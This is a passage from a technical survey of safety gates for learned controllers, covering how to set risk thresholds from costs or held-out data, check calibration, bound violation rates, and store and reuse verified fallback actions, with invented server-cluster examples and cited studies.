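A threshold that is too low sends many harmless proposals to the fallback, while one that is too high lets more dangerous proposals through. An operator who can quantify the harm from each kind of error can calculate the best threshold. Otherwise, the operator can use data to choose a threshold that keeps either the share of dangerous states the gate misses or the violations within a stated limit.

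### A threshold from costs

Suppose a violation costs C. The fallback is more cautious than the controller, so it loses L in performance each time it runs, and it still violates with probability f. Executing a proposal with risk r costs rC on average, while replacing it costs L + fC. Replacement is cheaper when rC > L + fC, or, dividing by C, when

r > f + L/C.

With the invented values C = 50, L = 1 and f = 0.005, the threshold is 0.005 + 1/50 = 0.025. At that risk, both choices have an expected loss of 1.25. At a risk of 0.10, executing the proposal has an expected loss of 5, so replacing it reduces the expected loss by 3.75. The threshold formula is a special case of a general rule for yes-or-no decisions, which *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) states in terms of the values of the four possible outcomes.

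Only the ratio of L to C matters, so the operator doesn't need to express either in money. The operator only has to say how many interventions are worth accepting to avoid one violation, which is 50 in the example if the fallback never fails. The threshold never falls below f, however bad a violation is, because with a lower threshold the fallback would replace some proposals that are safer than itself. The operator can also use the formula to examine a threshold that someone has already chosen. If the score in the glucose study by Liu and colleagues were a true probability and the fallback never failed, their threshold of 0.25 would mean that a violation is only four times as bad as an intervention.

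r, f and L must cover the same period. If r counts violations over the next two readings, f must too, and L must include all the performance lost if the fallback stays in control for both steps.

The fallback's own risk, f(s), usually depends on the state, so the gate should replace a proposal when r(s, a) − f(s) > L/C. Suppose L/C = 0.02. One proposal has a risk of 0.30 in a state where the fallback's risk is 0.29, and another has a risk of 0.04 where the fallback's is 0.005. The gate should allow the first and replace the second, although the first is far more dangerous. Replacing the first would lose L in performance and reduce the expected loss from violations by only 0.5L. Because the proposal and the fallback are both risky in that state, the system needs a better fallback or a human there.

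*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same form of rule from a different goal, which is to keep an existing policy's decisions as often as possible while holding the overall share of violations within a budget. If the true risks are known, the best rule switches to the fallback where that lowers the risk most, and its share of violations exactly equals the budget. No rule can meet the budget if even the safest available actions exceed it on average.

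### Checking and repairing calibration

The cost threshold is a probability, so the score must be one too. If proposals with a score of 0.02 actually violate 10% of the time, the gate accepts them at an average cost of 5 when the fallback would cost 1.25. An error that leaves the score on the correct side of the threshold does not change the gate's decision. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a score strictly needs to be calibrated only at the threshold, because the order of the scores is enough above and below it.

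Discounted scores and scores trained on weighted rows fail this test by design. The score in TRACE, a method covered later with the tests of responsiveness, ranks risk but is not a probability.

To check calibration, an engineer takes logged proposals that the estimator didn't train on, sorts them by score, and splits them into groups. In each group, the average score should match the observed share of violations. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), which predicts whether camera-guided vehicles will stay safe, uses groups of equal size. Equal-sized groups also suit a gate, because most of its scores are close to zero and groups covering equal score ranges would put nearly all proposals in one group. The following numbers are invented.

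| Average score | Proposals | Violations | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 0.010 | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 0.020 | 2,000 | 80 | 4.0% |
| 0.060 | 2,000 | 240 | 12.0% |

The low scores are accurate, but those in the upper two groups are at most half what they should be. With a threshold of 0.025, the gate would accept the third group, whose true risk is well above it. The sample is large enough to show this, because chance would move the observed 4.0% by only about 0.9 percentage points either way. With 200 proposals, the margin would be 2.8 points, and a true risk of 2% would still be plausible. These margins assume independent cases, so ten rows from one incident shouldn't count as ten cases. As in training, the outcomes of rejected proposals have to come from simulation or tests.

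Engineers often summarise such a table by the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and frequency. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, show that this error is hard to estimate reliably when the score can take any value between 0 and 1, and propose the cutoff calibration error instead. It adds up the gaps between outcomes and scores over an interval of scores, divides by the total number of cases, and takes the largest result over all intervals. In the table it is about 0.02, from the interval covering the upper two groups. The measure suits a gate because a small value guarantees that no other threshold on the score would do much better.

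But their proven margin of error is too wide for rare violations. At 95% confidence, it is about 0.25 with 8,000 cases and still 0.02 with a million. The real error is probably much smaller, but for a threshold of 0.025, counting violations near the threshold seems wiser than relying on this bound. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) aims for a measure that also covers decision rules of any other shape.

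When the observed risk rises with the score, the engineer can either convert every score into the observed frequency and keep the threshold at 0.025, or leave the scores alone and move the threshold. The two repairs are equivalent, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no other rule based on the score alone does better. In the table, a true risk of 2.5% lies halfway between the second and third groups, so the new threshold would be about 0.015. For the earlier estimator trained on extra violations, the threshold of 0.025 becomes a raw score of about 0.21.

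Two common ways to convert scores into probabilities are Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the cutoff error of isotonic regression shrinks towards zero as data accumulates, and give an example in which Platt scaling stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data. With only a few violations, however, each step is estimated from a handful of cases, and a smooth curve may be the better choice. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin try seven methods on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest calibration error.

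Calibration can't separate proposals that have the same score but different risks. Suppose half the proposals scored 0.02 come shortly after a restart and have a risk of 0.04, while the other half have no risk. The score is calibrated, but the gate accepts all of them, and each risky one has an expected loss of 2, compared with 1.25 if the gate had rejected it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this grouping loss. To reduce it, the estimator needs another input, such as the time since the last restart, or separate calibration for each group.

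### Rare violations and the break-even point

Because violations are rare, even a good gate is usually wrong when it intervenes. In another invented example, 100 of 10,000 proposals would cause a violation. The gate stops 90 of these, but it also stops 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495. Of its 585 interventions, 90 are correct, or 15.4%.

Whether this is good enough depends on the fallback. Without the gate there are 100 violations. With it there are the 10 it missed plus those that the fallback causes in the 585 flagged states. If the fallback violates with probability f there, the gate reduces violations only if

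10 + 585f < 100, so f < 90/585 = 15.4%.

In general, the gate breaks even when the fallback's violation rate in the flagged states equals the share of interventions that are correct. Suppose the gate flags N proposals, a share q of which would have violated, and the fallback violates in a share f of those cases. The gate prevents qN violations and the fallback adds fN. Counting only immediate violations, the gate therefore helps exactly when f < q.

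The condition is about the flagged states because a fallback that rarely fails on ordinary days may fail often when the system is already in trouble. At f = 0.5%, total violations fall from 100 to about 13. If f were 20% in the flagged states, the total would instead rise to 127. An operator who tests the fallback only under normal load would miss this higher failure rate. The count also excludes later effects, such as when the fallback prevents a violation now but leaves the system in a worse state.

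Costs give a second, stricter break-even point. With C = 50, L = 1 and f = 0.005, the 100 violations without a gate cost 5,000. With the gate, the ten missed violations cost 500 and the 585 interventions cost 1.25 each (L + fC), for a total of about 1,231. The gate saves about three quarters of the cost even though five out of six interventions are wrong.

Now suppose only 10 of the 10,000 proposals would violate, and the gate catches 9 of them while still stopping 5% of the others. Only 1.8% of its interventions then stop a proposal that would violate. Violations still fall from 10 to between 3 and 4, because 1.8% is above the fallback's violation rate of 0.5%. But the total cost rises from 500 to about 686, because 1.8% is below the cost threshold of 2.5%. A gate that lowers total cost in one system can therefore raise it in a system where fewer proposals would violate.

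An average of 15.4% correct interventions doesn't mean the threshold is too low. At the cost-based threshold, the least risky proposals replaced would violate only 2.5% of the time, but replacing them is still worthwhile. Raising the threshold until most interventions were correct would let through many proposals with a higher expected cost than the fallback.

### A quantile of known critical states

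If the operator can't weigh missed dangers against false alarms, or the score isn't a probability, they can start from states known to be dangerous. The estimator scores these states, and the operator sets the threshold so that only a chosen share, such as 10%, score below it and get past the gate. The score only has to rank states correctly by danger, but the method doesn't limit false alarms.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* sets its threshold using a disagreement score and a collection of critical states. The score measures how much several models disagree when they predict the future reward of the controller's action. Disagreement suggests that conditions differ from those in training. A state counts as critical if the controller does much worse there than a reference policy, in either constraint costs or reward. The study collected these states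 from synthetic shifts in the daily profiles of load, solar output and prices, including demand surges, solar dropouts, price spikes, steep evening ramps and combinations of these.

The study then tested the complete system on a simulated European low-voltage network with 907 connection points. When the threshold allowed 10% of critical states to be missed, the fallback ran in 75.8% of the held-out episodes. It removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in critical states and 90.7% of the shortfall in reward. When the threshold allowed 20% to be missed, the fallback ran in 61.5% of episodes and still removed 88.0% of the excess constraint cost.

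The score is clearly better than chance. Handing over 61.5% of episodes at random would remove about 61.5% of the excess cost, even if the fallback fixed each one completely. But the fallback optimiser handles many of the episodes, and the learned controller's speed helps only in the rest.

The score's rank correlation with excess constraint cost was 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Four standard novelty detectors recognised unfamiliar episodes about as well, but their scores had almost no correlation with this cost (0.04 to 0.11). Unfamiliar conditions are thus not always harmful, and a score that reflects the controller's own uncertainty is more useful. However, this score can miss risky actions in familiar conditions, where it stays low because all the models agree.

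The chosen miss rate holds exactly only for the states used to set the threshold, so the operator needs a small correction to extend it to new states. With 99 critical states and an allowed miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new critical state is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the threshold at most 10% of the time. With fewer than nine critical states, no threshold based on them gives this guarantee.

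*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this correction for a robot that must not spill a bottle. The method takes the short sequence of actions that caused each recorded spill and sets the threshold for switching to the fallback at a quantile of these sequences' scores.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that swapping old and new cases wouldn't change the probabilities. Real critical states must therefore resemble the collected ones. If a grid fails in a way that the synthetic shifts don't include, the 10% guarantee no longer applies. One response is to adjust the threshold during operation, which is discussed later with the problem of keeping the gate valid.

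### Bounding violations with held-out data

The correction above is a simple case of conformal calibration, a family of methods that use held-out data to bound an error rate. The bound holds for a finite sample, whatever the distribution of the data. The same idea can limit how often the gated system as a whole violates its safety constraints.

Joshi and colleagues try each candidate threshold on n held-out cases. They count the violations that would occur with the gate in place, add one as if the next, unseen case were a violation, and divide by n + 1. They choose the highest threshold whose result is within the budget. With a budget of 1% and 999 cases, the chosen threshold can allow at most nine violations. With the same budget and fewer than 99 cases, no threshold passes, because 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds 1%.

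If the fallback never causes a violation and the cases are exchangeable, the expected violation rate stays within the budget. The proof relies on the fact that, with such a fallback, lowering the threshold can never cause a violation. An operator can therefore safely use the lower of this threshold and the one derived from costs.

This logic no longer holds if the fallback sometimes fails, because lowering the threshold can then replace a good action with a bad one. Here Joshi and colleagues prove the weaker result that the excess over the budget shrinks roughly in proportion to log(n)/n. The result assumes that the cases are independent, that switching at higher scores reduces risk on average, and that some technical conditions hold.

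The tests cover X-ray diagnosis, the routing of questions to a language model, and a synthetic task. In the X-ray task, the patient's condition doesn't depend on the decision, so knowing the condition is enough to tell whether each possible decision would have been wrong. In a running system, the action changes the outcome, so the operator also needs simulated or test results for whichever of the two actions the system didn't execute.

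The choice of what counts as one calibration case also matters. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) calibrates a planner for damaged robots on 100 robots and counts each robot as one case, however many steps it takes. For a cluster, the comparable unit would probably be a day or an incident. The paper's fallback has zero loss by definition. The resulting bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a loss above it. The bound also doesn't cover robots with kinds of damage outside the original population.

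### When the new threshold changes the data

A new threshold changes which actions the system receives, and therefore which states it enters. Held-out data collected before the change is then no longer exchangeable with the data the system produces after it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) gives an extreme example. A safety margin is calibrated on runs of a policy that is safe with probability 1, but a controller that uses this margin leaves the safe region with probability 1. The controller moves the system differently, and all the model errors it encounters fall outside the range of the calibration data.

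One remedy is to calibrate twice. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) first sets the rule for switching to a learned fallback, which has no safety guarantee of its own. It then holds the whole system fixed, runs it to collect new trajectories, and calculates a bound from them. This bound holds for future trajectories generated in the same way. If the operator later changes the threshold, new trajectories must be collected and the bound recalculated.

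This requires running the new arrangement before anyone knows how safe it is. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the effect of the change from data that a safe policy has already produced. Its method limits how much more often the new policy may choose an action than the safe policy does, and doesn't use a risk estimator.

In an invented example, the safe policy runs sixteen servers in 90% of steps and fifteen in 10%. The new policy saves energy by running sixteen in only 20% of steps and fifteen in 80%. In a log of 1,000 steps under the safe policy, there were 10 violations in the 100 steps with fifteen servers and none in the 900 steps with sixteen. The operator tolerates a violation rate of 4%.

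1. Choose a cap, β. For each action, take the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescale the results to add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.
2. Reweight the log. Each logged step receives the weight w = (probability under the blended policy)/(probability under the safe policy). An action that the blended policy would choose three times as often counts three times as much.
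3. Estimate the risk. Add up the weights of the steps with violations, add the largest possible weight for an unseen next step that is assumed to violate, and divide by the total of all weights, including that extra one.
4. Start with the smallest cap and raise it until the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance. Keep the last cap that passed.

| Cap β | Steps with fifteen servers | Weight of each logged step with fifteen | Estimated risk |
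|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 1.0 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.0 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 33% | 3.3 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.5% |

The search stops at 2 and keeps a cap of 1. The system will run fifteen servers in a third of steps, instead of in 80% of steps as it would under the new policy. To do this, it draws an action from the new policy, always accepts sixteen servers, accepts fifteen one time in eight, and draws again after each rejection.

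The weights correct for the shift that the new policy causes. The log already contains the system's responses to actions, so the method doesn't have to predict them. Only the frequency of each action changes, and both policies' probabilities are known. The method accepts a cap only if every more cautious cap also passes, because choosing the boldest policy with an acceptable estimate would favour policies whose risk happens to be underestimated. After the blended policy has run, its data is added to the log, and the next round compares the candidate with a mixture of all earlier policies.

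Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most α + max(α, B − α) · ε, where α is the tolerance, B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the average relative change in the cap when one case in the data is replaced by another. In the example, α is 0.04 and B is 1, so if replacing a case changes the cap by 1% on average, the bound is just under 5% instead of 4%. The proof uses exact weights, which require too much computation, so the practical algorithm approximates them.

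The guarantee assumes that the safe policy's true risk is within the tolerance and that the two policies can choose the same actions. For example, a fallback that always runs sixteen servers would provide no information about running fifteen. The guarantee also holds only on average, so it doesn't show that a particular action is safe in a particular state.

The assumption hardest to meet in a running system is that the mix of states stays the same. The weights correct for a change in actions, but running fifteen servers also leaves longer queues, which change the next state. To account for this, an engineer could treat a whole episode as one action, but the weights would then multiply from step to step. A weight of 2 at each of ten steps would become 1,024, so a few logged episodes would dominate the estimate.

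In experiments on choosing training data, the method kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell. In a synthetic test modelled on molecular design, the share of unusable sequences rose above 80% without control. Moderate control improved the search for better sequences, but only with tolerances above 60%, far more than a network or grid operator would accept. None of the experiments involved a running plant or network. For these systems, *Conformal Policy Control* seems most useful for choosing a cautious first version of the gate, which is then fixed and given a fresh test.

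## Storing verified actions and deciding when to reuse them

After rejecting a proposed action, the gate has less than one control step to find a safer one. A store of verified actions makes this quick because they were checked in advance. But each stored action is safe only under certain conditions, and the gate often needs one just after conditions have changed.

### Why repeating a safe action can break the limit

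In the invented server example, an operator verifies that at a load of 800 requests per second, twelve servers keep mean latency at 30 milliseconds, well below the limit of 50. The gate stores "twelve servers" as its last verified action. The load then jumps to 1,100, and the controller proposes fourteen servers, which would give 47 milliseconds. Because this is so close to the limit, the estimator scores the proposal as too risky, and the gate runs twelve servers instead. Each server now receives about 92 requests per second, and latency rises to 120 milliseconds.

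With the gate, latency is more than twice the limit, which the cluster would have met without it. The verification was correct, but the store didn't include the range of loads at which twelve servers are safe, which is anything up to 960 requests per second, or 80 per server.

One remedy is to store the validity range with the action. At a load of 1,100, the gate can then rule out twelve servers and look for another record, such as sixteen servers, which is valid up to 1,280 and gives a latency of 32 milliseconds at this load. Another remedy is to store the action in a form that scales with the state. Twelve servers at a load of 800 is one server per 66.7 requests per second. At 1,100, this ratio gives 16.5, so the gate runs seventeen servers and latency is about 28 milliseconds.

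The ratio uses three more servers than the controller asked for. It also has a limited validity range, since a cluster of twenty servers can follow it only up to a load of about 1,333. Its safety depends on each server's capacity as well. If an update lowers capacity from 100 requests per second to 90, the ratio still keeps latency at or below 43 milliseconds. At 80, latency exceeds the limit at every load above 600, while a fixed setting of twelve servers remains safe up to 720. Because a scaled action works in more states, an error in it also affects more states.

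Stored mouse clicks have the same problem, because a stored position can miss its button after the window is resized. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) stores procedures for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. For each click, it stores a small picture of the button, searches the current screen for it at different sizes, and clicks on the match. In a test with 200 stored clicks on randomly resized screenshots, it accepted 190 matches, all within ten pixels of the correct position. It rejected the others mainly because several places on the screen looked alike.

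### What a record contains

A record should let the gate decide whether an action applies now without repeating the verification. For the twelve servers, it could look like this (all values are invented):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Run twelve servers |
| State when verified | Load of 800 requests per second, no backlog, latency of 30 ms |
| Validity range | Load up to 960, with each server able to handle 100 requests per second |
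| Evidence | Latency formula, plus 40 separate uses without a violation |
| Age | Verified 20 days ago, on the current software version |

The recorded latency is useful even when the action works. Suppose twelve servers at a load of 800 now give 38 milliseconds instead of 30. That is still within the limit, but by the latency formula each server can now handle only about 93 requests per second. The validity range therefore ends near a load of 876, and the operator can correct the record before anything goes wrong.

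Zhao and colleagues' records have similar fields, including preconditions, expected effects, evidence that the procedure worked, and a status. The records also mark which inputs may change. For instance, an agent can enter a different customer's name but can't change which button saves the form. In tests on 50 procedures, the system accepted all 50 permitted changes and rejected all 50 forbidden ones.

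### Admission and the value of a clean record

An action should enter the store only after its full effect is known. In the earlier training log, going from sixteen servers to fifteen looked safe at the next reading but led to a violation at the following one. A rule that required only one good reading would have stored this unsafe action.

*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* uses such a rule for simulated robots. A danger score ranges from 0 to 1, and an action enters the buffer if the score was at least 0.5 before it and below 0.5 one step later. The rule is easy to apply during training, but it can admit an action that did nothing to reduce the danger, for example when a moving obstacle happened to go away.

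Zhao and colleagues use a stricter rule, admitting a procedure only if every step worked and a separate evaluator confirmed the finished result. Even so, one success was weak evidence that a procedure would work again. When they reran 159 admitted procedures at a lower screen resolution, with an agent available to repair individual steps, 14 failed.

The formula given earlier for simulated runs also applies to independent uses in operation. After 300 such uses without a violation, an operator can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%, because 0.99^300 is about 0.049. After n uses without a violation, the upper bound on the rate is close to 3/n unless n is small.

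| Independent uses without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The cost calculation in the previous section assumed a fallback that violates in 0.5% of cases. It would take 598 uses without a violation to support that assumption from operation alone. The robot buffer requires only one success, which is almost no evidence about the rate. Even the 50 rejections out of 50 in the EchoPath test are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

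Successive control steps don't count as independent uses. Suppose the gate used the twelve servers 20 times, for 15 steps each time, without a violation. That is 300 clean steps but only 20 separate uses, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of a violation during a use is about 14%. Even these 20 uses may be too similar to count separately if they all happened on the same afternoon.

In *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 random network layouts and obtained 1,260 values per layout for each method, from different steps and settings. For their main comparison, they averaged the values within each layout and calculated the margin of error from the 20 averages. This was more careful than treating all 25,200 values as independent, which would have made the results look far more certain.

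Choosing actions for their clean records also introduces a bias. If a store holds 100 actions that each violate in 1% of uses, about five of them will have a clean record after 300 uses by luck. An operator who keeps only those five can't apply the 1% bound to them as if they had been chosen in advance. Uses recorded after the selection would give a fair estimate.

The uses also have to come from the right states. Three hundred clean uses at a load of 800 are weak evidence that the action is safe at 950. If latency only ever rises with load, a clean use at 950 also supports the action at 800, so testing near the upper end of the intended range is more efficient than collecting many easy successes in the middle.

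### Whether the best action so far is verified

Almohammedi and colleagues use their stored action to settle a conflict in Open RAN, a mobile network architecture in which programs from different vendors, called xApps, can control the same base station. One xApp requests a transmit power of 0.01 watts to save energy, while another requests about 40 watts to improve coverage. An arbiter chooses one of 21 power levels from the lower request to the higher, inclusive.

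A digital twin, a simulation of the live network, proposes the action instead of a learned controller. The twin predicts a utility for each power level, equal to data throughput minus a weight times the power used. The arbiter follows the twin's choice as long as the twin's recent predictions have been accurate enough. Otherwise, it returns to the "last-known-good" action, the one with the highest utility observed so far on the live network. The store contains only this action and its utility.

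In the tests, when the twin overestimated the transmit power of neighbouring cells by 10 decibels, always following the twin lost 11.19 units of utility relative to the best choice. Having the stored action available reduced the loss to 0.55 units and raised throughput from about 53 to 64 megabits per second.

But an action with high utility can still violate the constraints. Almohammedi and colleagues say their arbiter doesn't enforce service-quality limits, though they did score it against two such targets, a minimum throughput and a maximum power of about 0.08 watts. It met 74% of these targets on average, whereas a policy of always granting the energy-saving request met all of them. In the test with the large drop in losses, the arbiter's power was about 0.6 to 0.8 watts, roughly eight to ten times the maximum. "Last-known-good" here means good for the chosen trade-off, so an operator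 with a hard power limit couldn't treat the action as verified.

The tests also don't cover a changing live network, where a stored action is most likely to fail. The twin's assumptions drifted, but the simulated live network stayed the same throughout each run, so an action that had worked once kept working. The method assumes that the best action changes slowly, and the paper notes that a fast-changing network may need a way to age old records. As designed, the method replaces a stored action only with one that has a higher utility. A server cluster controlled this way would remember the setting that had saved the most energy, perhaps three servers on a quiet night, and use it during the morning peak.

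A small change would bring the design closer to verification. The arbiter could first discard every action that broke a constraint, then store the remaining action with the highest utility, along with the traffic and interference at the time. It would still need enough separate uses of that action to support the claim that the action is safe.

### Finding a record that fits

When the store holds many records, retrieving the one from the most similar state seems natural. The robot buffer finds similar states with k-means clustering, which sorts states into groups around shared centres. When danger reaches 0.5, the program finds the current state's group. If the controller's proposed action is stored there, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot takes the stored action that earned the highest reward.

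The number of groups affected how often the robot failed in a navigation task. The failure rate was 0.45 when the number of groups was about the square root of the number of records, and 0.56 when it was about the tenth root, which gives only two groups for 900 records. Large groups probably combine situations that need different responses.

Adding the buffer to an existing safe-learning method reduced the total number of failures during training in five of six tasks. Failures fell by more than half in the navigation task and didn't change in the sixth task, turning a pen in a robot hand. The buffer stores only single actions, and the paper acknowledges that some situations may need a sequence. The final failure rates would be far too high for a network or a cluster, but the method was designed to make learning less dangerous.

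Similarity alone is a poor guide to reuse when a difference from the verified state is dangerous in only one direction. Suppose the store has one record for thirteen servers, verified at a load of 1,030, and another for sixteen servers, verified at 1,200. At a load of 1,100, the record for thirteen servers is closer, but running thirteen would give a response time of 65 milliseconds. The gate should first select the records whose validity range includes the current state, then choose among them by cost or performance.

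EchoPath follows this order more closely. Its score combines the similarity of the task description with several checks, including whether the application matches and whether the procedure passed its evaluation. A procedure must pass every check and reach the minimum score, so a close match in wording can't make up for the wrong application. With 500 unrelated procedures added to the store, EchoPath still found the correct one every time, but the average search time rose from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. That would be fast enough for the cluster, with its ten-second control steps, but too slow for a network that needs a decision every 100 milliseconds.

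Averaging two good records isn't always safe either. Almohammedi and colleagues tested a version of their arbiter that blends the twin's choice with the stored action instead of switching between them. Its average loss was 0.059, compared with 0.017 for switching, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst actions. Throughput in their network dips at some intermediate power levels, so a blend of two good settings can perform worse than either one.

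### Checking the conditions before execution

A record that matches the load may still be unsafe to reuse. If servers take two steps to start, as in the training example, asking for seventeen when only twelve are running leaves latency at 120 milliseconds for the first 20 seconds. A backlog causes a similar problem. Sixteen servers at a load of 1,200 can clear 400 extra requests per second, so they need 20 seconds to clear a backlog of 8,000, although the latency formula gives 40 milliseconds. The precondition check therefore has to include the load, the number of running servers and the queue length.

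The check also needs a margin for changes before the next decision. If the load can rise by 80 within one step, the gate should allow twelve servers only for loads up to 880, not 960.

A precondition check can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested theirs with screenshots from 50 procedures. It accepted 49 of 50 suitable starting screens and 46 of 50 that had partly changed but were still usable. It also wrongly accepted 11 of 50 unsuitable screens, even though these came from a different application where possible, which should have made them easier to reject. EchoPath can still stop at a later step if it doesn't find the expected button, but a gate that changes the number of servers or the power of a transmitter has no later check before the action takes effect.

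*xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks each action against the network's current limits instead of a stored range. Its arbiter combines requests from several xApps, some driven by large language models, into one setting for the mobile network. The limits include physical ones, such as maximum transmit power, and operator rules, such as a minimum data rate for protected users.

Checking an action takes a single pass through the list of limits, but computing a new one requires an optimisation that may not finish in time. As in Sha's sorting example, it is easier to check a result than to produce one. When the deadline arrives, the arbiter uses the first available option from this list:

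1. The newly computed action, if it is ready and has passed the check.
2. A standby action verified during the current step, which is available only at steps where the arbiter also reviews slower settings, such as which cells are on.
3. The action from the previous step, if it still meets the current limits.
4. A conservative baseline action, which leaves the slower settings unchanged and uses as little transmit power as the limits allow.

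Repeating the previous action after a fresh check is a form of safe-action replay. Because the check tests the action against the current state, the gate doesn't need to compare that state with an old one. But the check is only as accurate as the model it uses, and it needs current measurements. To allow for outdated measurements in their simulations, Xia and colleagues added the largest increase in interference that could occur within one step.

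They also tested the arbiter on a small real network with four devices and a decision every 100 milliseconds. In 540 steps, the optimisation was late 58 times and finished without a verified result another 33 times. The arbiter therefore used the other options in about 17% of steps, and no executed action broke the limits in the model. The test covered radio spectrum allocation but not transmit power.

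A simpler method that only cut requests back to the physical limits did much worse in simulations, leaving at least one protected user below the promised data rate in 65–92% of steps. A physically possible action can still break the operator's constraint, so the check has to include both kinds of limit.

The safety guarantee assumes that the baseline action always meets the limits, so at least one safe action must exist at every step. The simulations used only network conditions in which the protected users' minimum rates were achievable. In a severe outage, those rates may not be achievable, and then neither the arbiter nor any store can provide a safe action. The operator has to decide beforehand which limit to give up first.

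### Returning to an earlier position

In *SafeLoop*, a program decides about once a second whether the robot arm should continue, store its current position or go back to a stored one. Each record contains the arm's joint positions, the predicted risk and the time. To go back, the program selects the stored position with the lowest predicted risk and plans a path to it. If it can't find a path that passes a collision check, it doesn't go back.

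These positions have two advantages over an action that a model only predicts to be safe, although they aren't certified as safe. The arm has already been in the stored position, and the collision check tests the way back separately from the risk prediction. The position may still be unsafe now, because an object may have moved there since the arm left.

The tests covered 24 simulated tasks with 16 runs each. With one of the robot controllers, the share of runs in which the arm collided, got stuck or moved uncontrollably fell from 20.8% to 5.2%. The share in which it dropped, knocked over or disturbed an object fell from 30.2% to 6.8%. Task success hardly changed, at 59.6% compared with 59.4%. When the controller chose a new action without first returning to an earlier position, the two hazard rates were 16.6% and 13.5%, so going back helped. On real robots, hazards fell by about 78% on average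 across three tasks with 25 runs each.

Going back restores the arm but not its surroundings. A dropped cup stays on the floor, and a controller that always responds the same way may repeat its mistake. In some simulated runs, the program could also reset the simulator's state if the arm couldn't move back normally, but the real world can't be reset this way. A server cluster has similar limits, because returning to yesterday's server count doesn't bring back yesterday's load or remove the requests already waiting.

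### Learning the validity range

The latency formula gives the range for twelve servers directly, but many real systems have no such formula. In *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) use measurements to learn a safe region for a mobile network whose base-station software runs on shared cloud servers. The safe region is the set of settings, such as processor and bandwidth allocations, for which the network meets its requirements.

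Their method starts with a map of which variables influence which others, based on knowledge of the network's design. The map for their test network has 220 variables and 367 direct influences. The method first observes normal operation and estimates an initial safe region. It then deliberately changes settings in ways likely to reduce uncertainty, and gradually enlarges the region. The map helps separate real effects from coincidences, such as large server counts seeming dangerous because they occurred at high load.

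Hammar and colleagues prove that the learned region is safe with a chosen probability, under some assumptions about the network. They report that, on a 5G test network, their method needed up to ten times fewer samples than methods that ignore the causal structure.

Hammar and colleagues use Gaussian processes, statistical models that return both a prediction and its uncertainty. An engineer could use the same kind of model to estimate the conditions under which a stored action is safe. In an invented example, the model predicts the correct latency for twelve servers, with a standard deviation of 3 milliseconds. If the engineer requires the prediction plus two standard deviations to stay below 50 milliseconds, the action's validity range ends at a load of about 927 instead of 960. If more measurements reduce the standard deviation to 1 millisecond, the range extends to 950.

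Collecting those measurements carries some risk because the most informative loads are close to the limit. Hammar and colleagues say that the experiments can also run on a test network or a digital twin. This protects customers, but the resulting range depends on how closely the copy matches the live system.

### Expiry and removal

The published designs differ widely in what they store and when they remove it.

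| Design | Contents of the store | When an entry is removed |
|---|---|---|
| *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* | Actions that once led out of danger, with the state and reward | Never |
| Almohammedi and colleagues | One action and its utility | When another action earns a higher utility |
| *SafeLoop* | Arm positions with predicted risk and time | At the end of the run |
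| Xia and colleagues | A standby action and the previous action | When the next step replaces it |
| Zhao and colleagues | Complete procedures with preconditions, evidence and status | When it is withdrawn as outdated, unsafe or in need of repair |

Short-lived records avoid most problems with age, but they can't accumulate much evidence. On a server cluster, collecting evidence from 300 separate uses of the same setting may require keeping its record for months. The cluster then needs explicit rules for when that evidence no longer counts.

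A system change affects calculated limits and records of past use differently. After an update that lowers each server's capacity to 90 requests per second, the engineer can recalculate the range for twelve servers, which now ends at 840. The clean uses from before the update no longer support the action in the same way, because they came from a faster system. A cautious rule is to restart the count after every software or hardware change. Keeping the gate valid therefore depends partly on how quickly the operator notices unannounced changes.

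A violation should suspend the record at once, but the next step depends on whether the load was within the validity range. If it was outside, the record may be correct and the precondition check faulty. If it was inside, the range or the model behind it is wrong, and other records based on the same model need checking too. EchoPath can quarantine a procedure in such cases, or create a repaired version as a separate branch. It also keeps the history of withdrawn procedures, so an engineer can later find out why the system acted as it did.

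Reinstating a suspended action takes more evidence than storing it did. One violation in 300 independent uses raises the 95% upper bound on the violation rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Bringing the bound back to 1% takes 473 uses in total, with no further violation. If the engineer has changed the action or its range, the earlier uses no longer apply and the count restarts from zero.

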